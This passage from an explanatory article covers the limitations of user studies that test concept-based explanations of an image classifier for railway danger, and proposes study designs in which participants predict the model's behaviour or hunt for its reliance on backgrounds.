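The experiments used no real AI, so they show how people respond to a pattern whose meaning the researchers chose, not whether the images described a model correctly. A real explanation method would produce less tidy patterns. It might keep the background in four images out of five, or let distance and direction vary together. Müller says that methods for explaining abstract categories such as danger don't exist yet, and recommends starting with ordinary object classifiers.

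Neither experiment included snippets that all showed the same wrong relation, such as five people standing far from the tracks to explain a photograph of someone on them. People may therefore have given varied relations a low rating of 39.9 because they disliked the inconsistency or because the snippets no longer conveyed the danger. For actions, people rated consistently wrong snippets about the same as varied ones, but they cared less about actions, so this may not hold for relations.

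The participants were not railway experts either. Müller and Schmidt (2025), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 train drivers about photographs with possible obstacles and asked what would make a collision more or less likely. The drivers considered people's actions, movement and state of mind as well as their location. Drivers might therefore object more strongly than the participants to snippets that lose the action. Still images are also a limitation for drivers, because a single photograph can't show whether someone beside the track is slowing down.

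The most important limitation is that participants rated the AI's performance and didn't have to find errors. Someone might notice that all five backgrounds are identical, conclude that the AI depends on them and still give it 55 points because its label was correct. Someone who didn't notice the backgrounds might also give it 55 points, so the ratings don't show who understood the explanation.

To distinguish them, a study could ask people to predict whether the AI would also recognise this danger at a different place. A person who has understood that the AI depends on the background should say no. CRAFT's explanations helped people with this kind of prediction task for the biased husky and wolf classifier. But Müller and Klausing point out that when explanations helped people discover a bias in earlier studies, the bias typically involved something a single patch could show, such as a watermark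 on an x-ray.

Another option is to tell people directly to look for faults, as the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) does. Its instructions describe a wolf classifier that has learned to rely on snow, and ask participants to mark the concepts that a model should not be using. For one of the two models in the study, the concepts are words, and the researchers added some potentially misleading ones to the list. Participants can mark the word "snow" as soon as they read it, but to find a background that recurs in five railway scenes, they would first have to compare the images and recognise the background as a concept.
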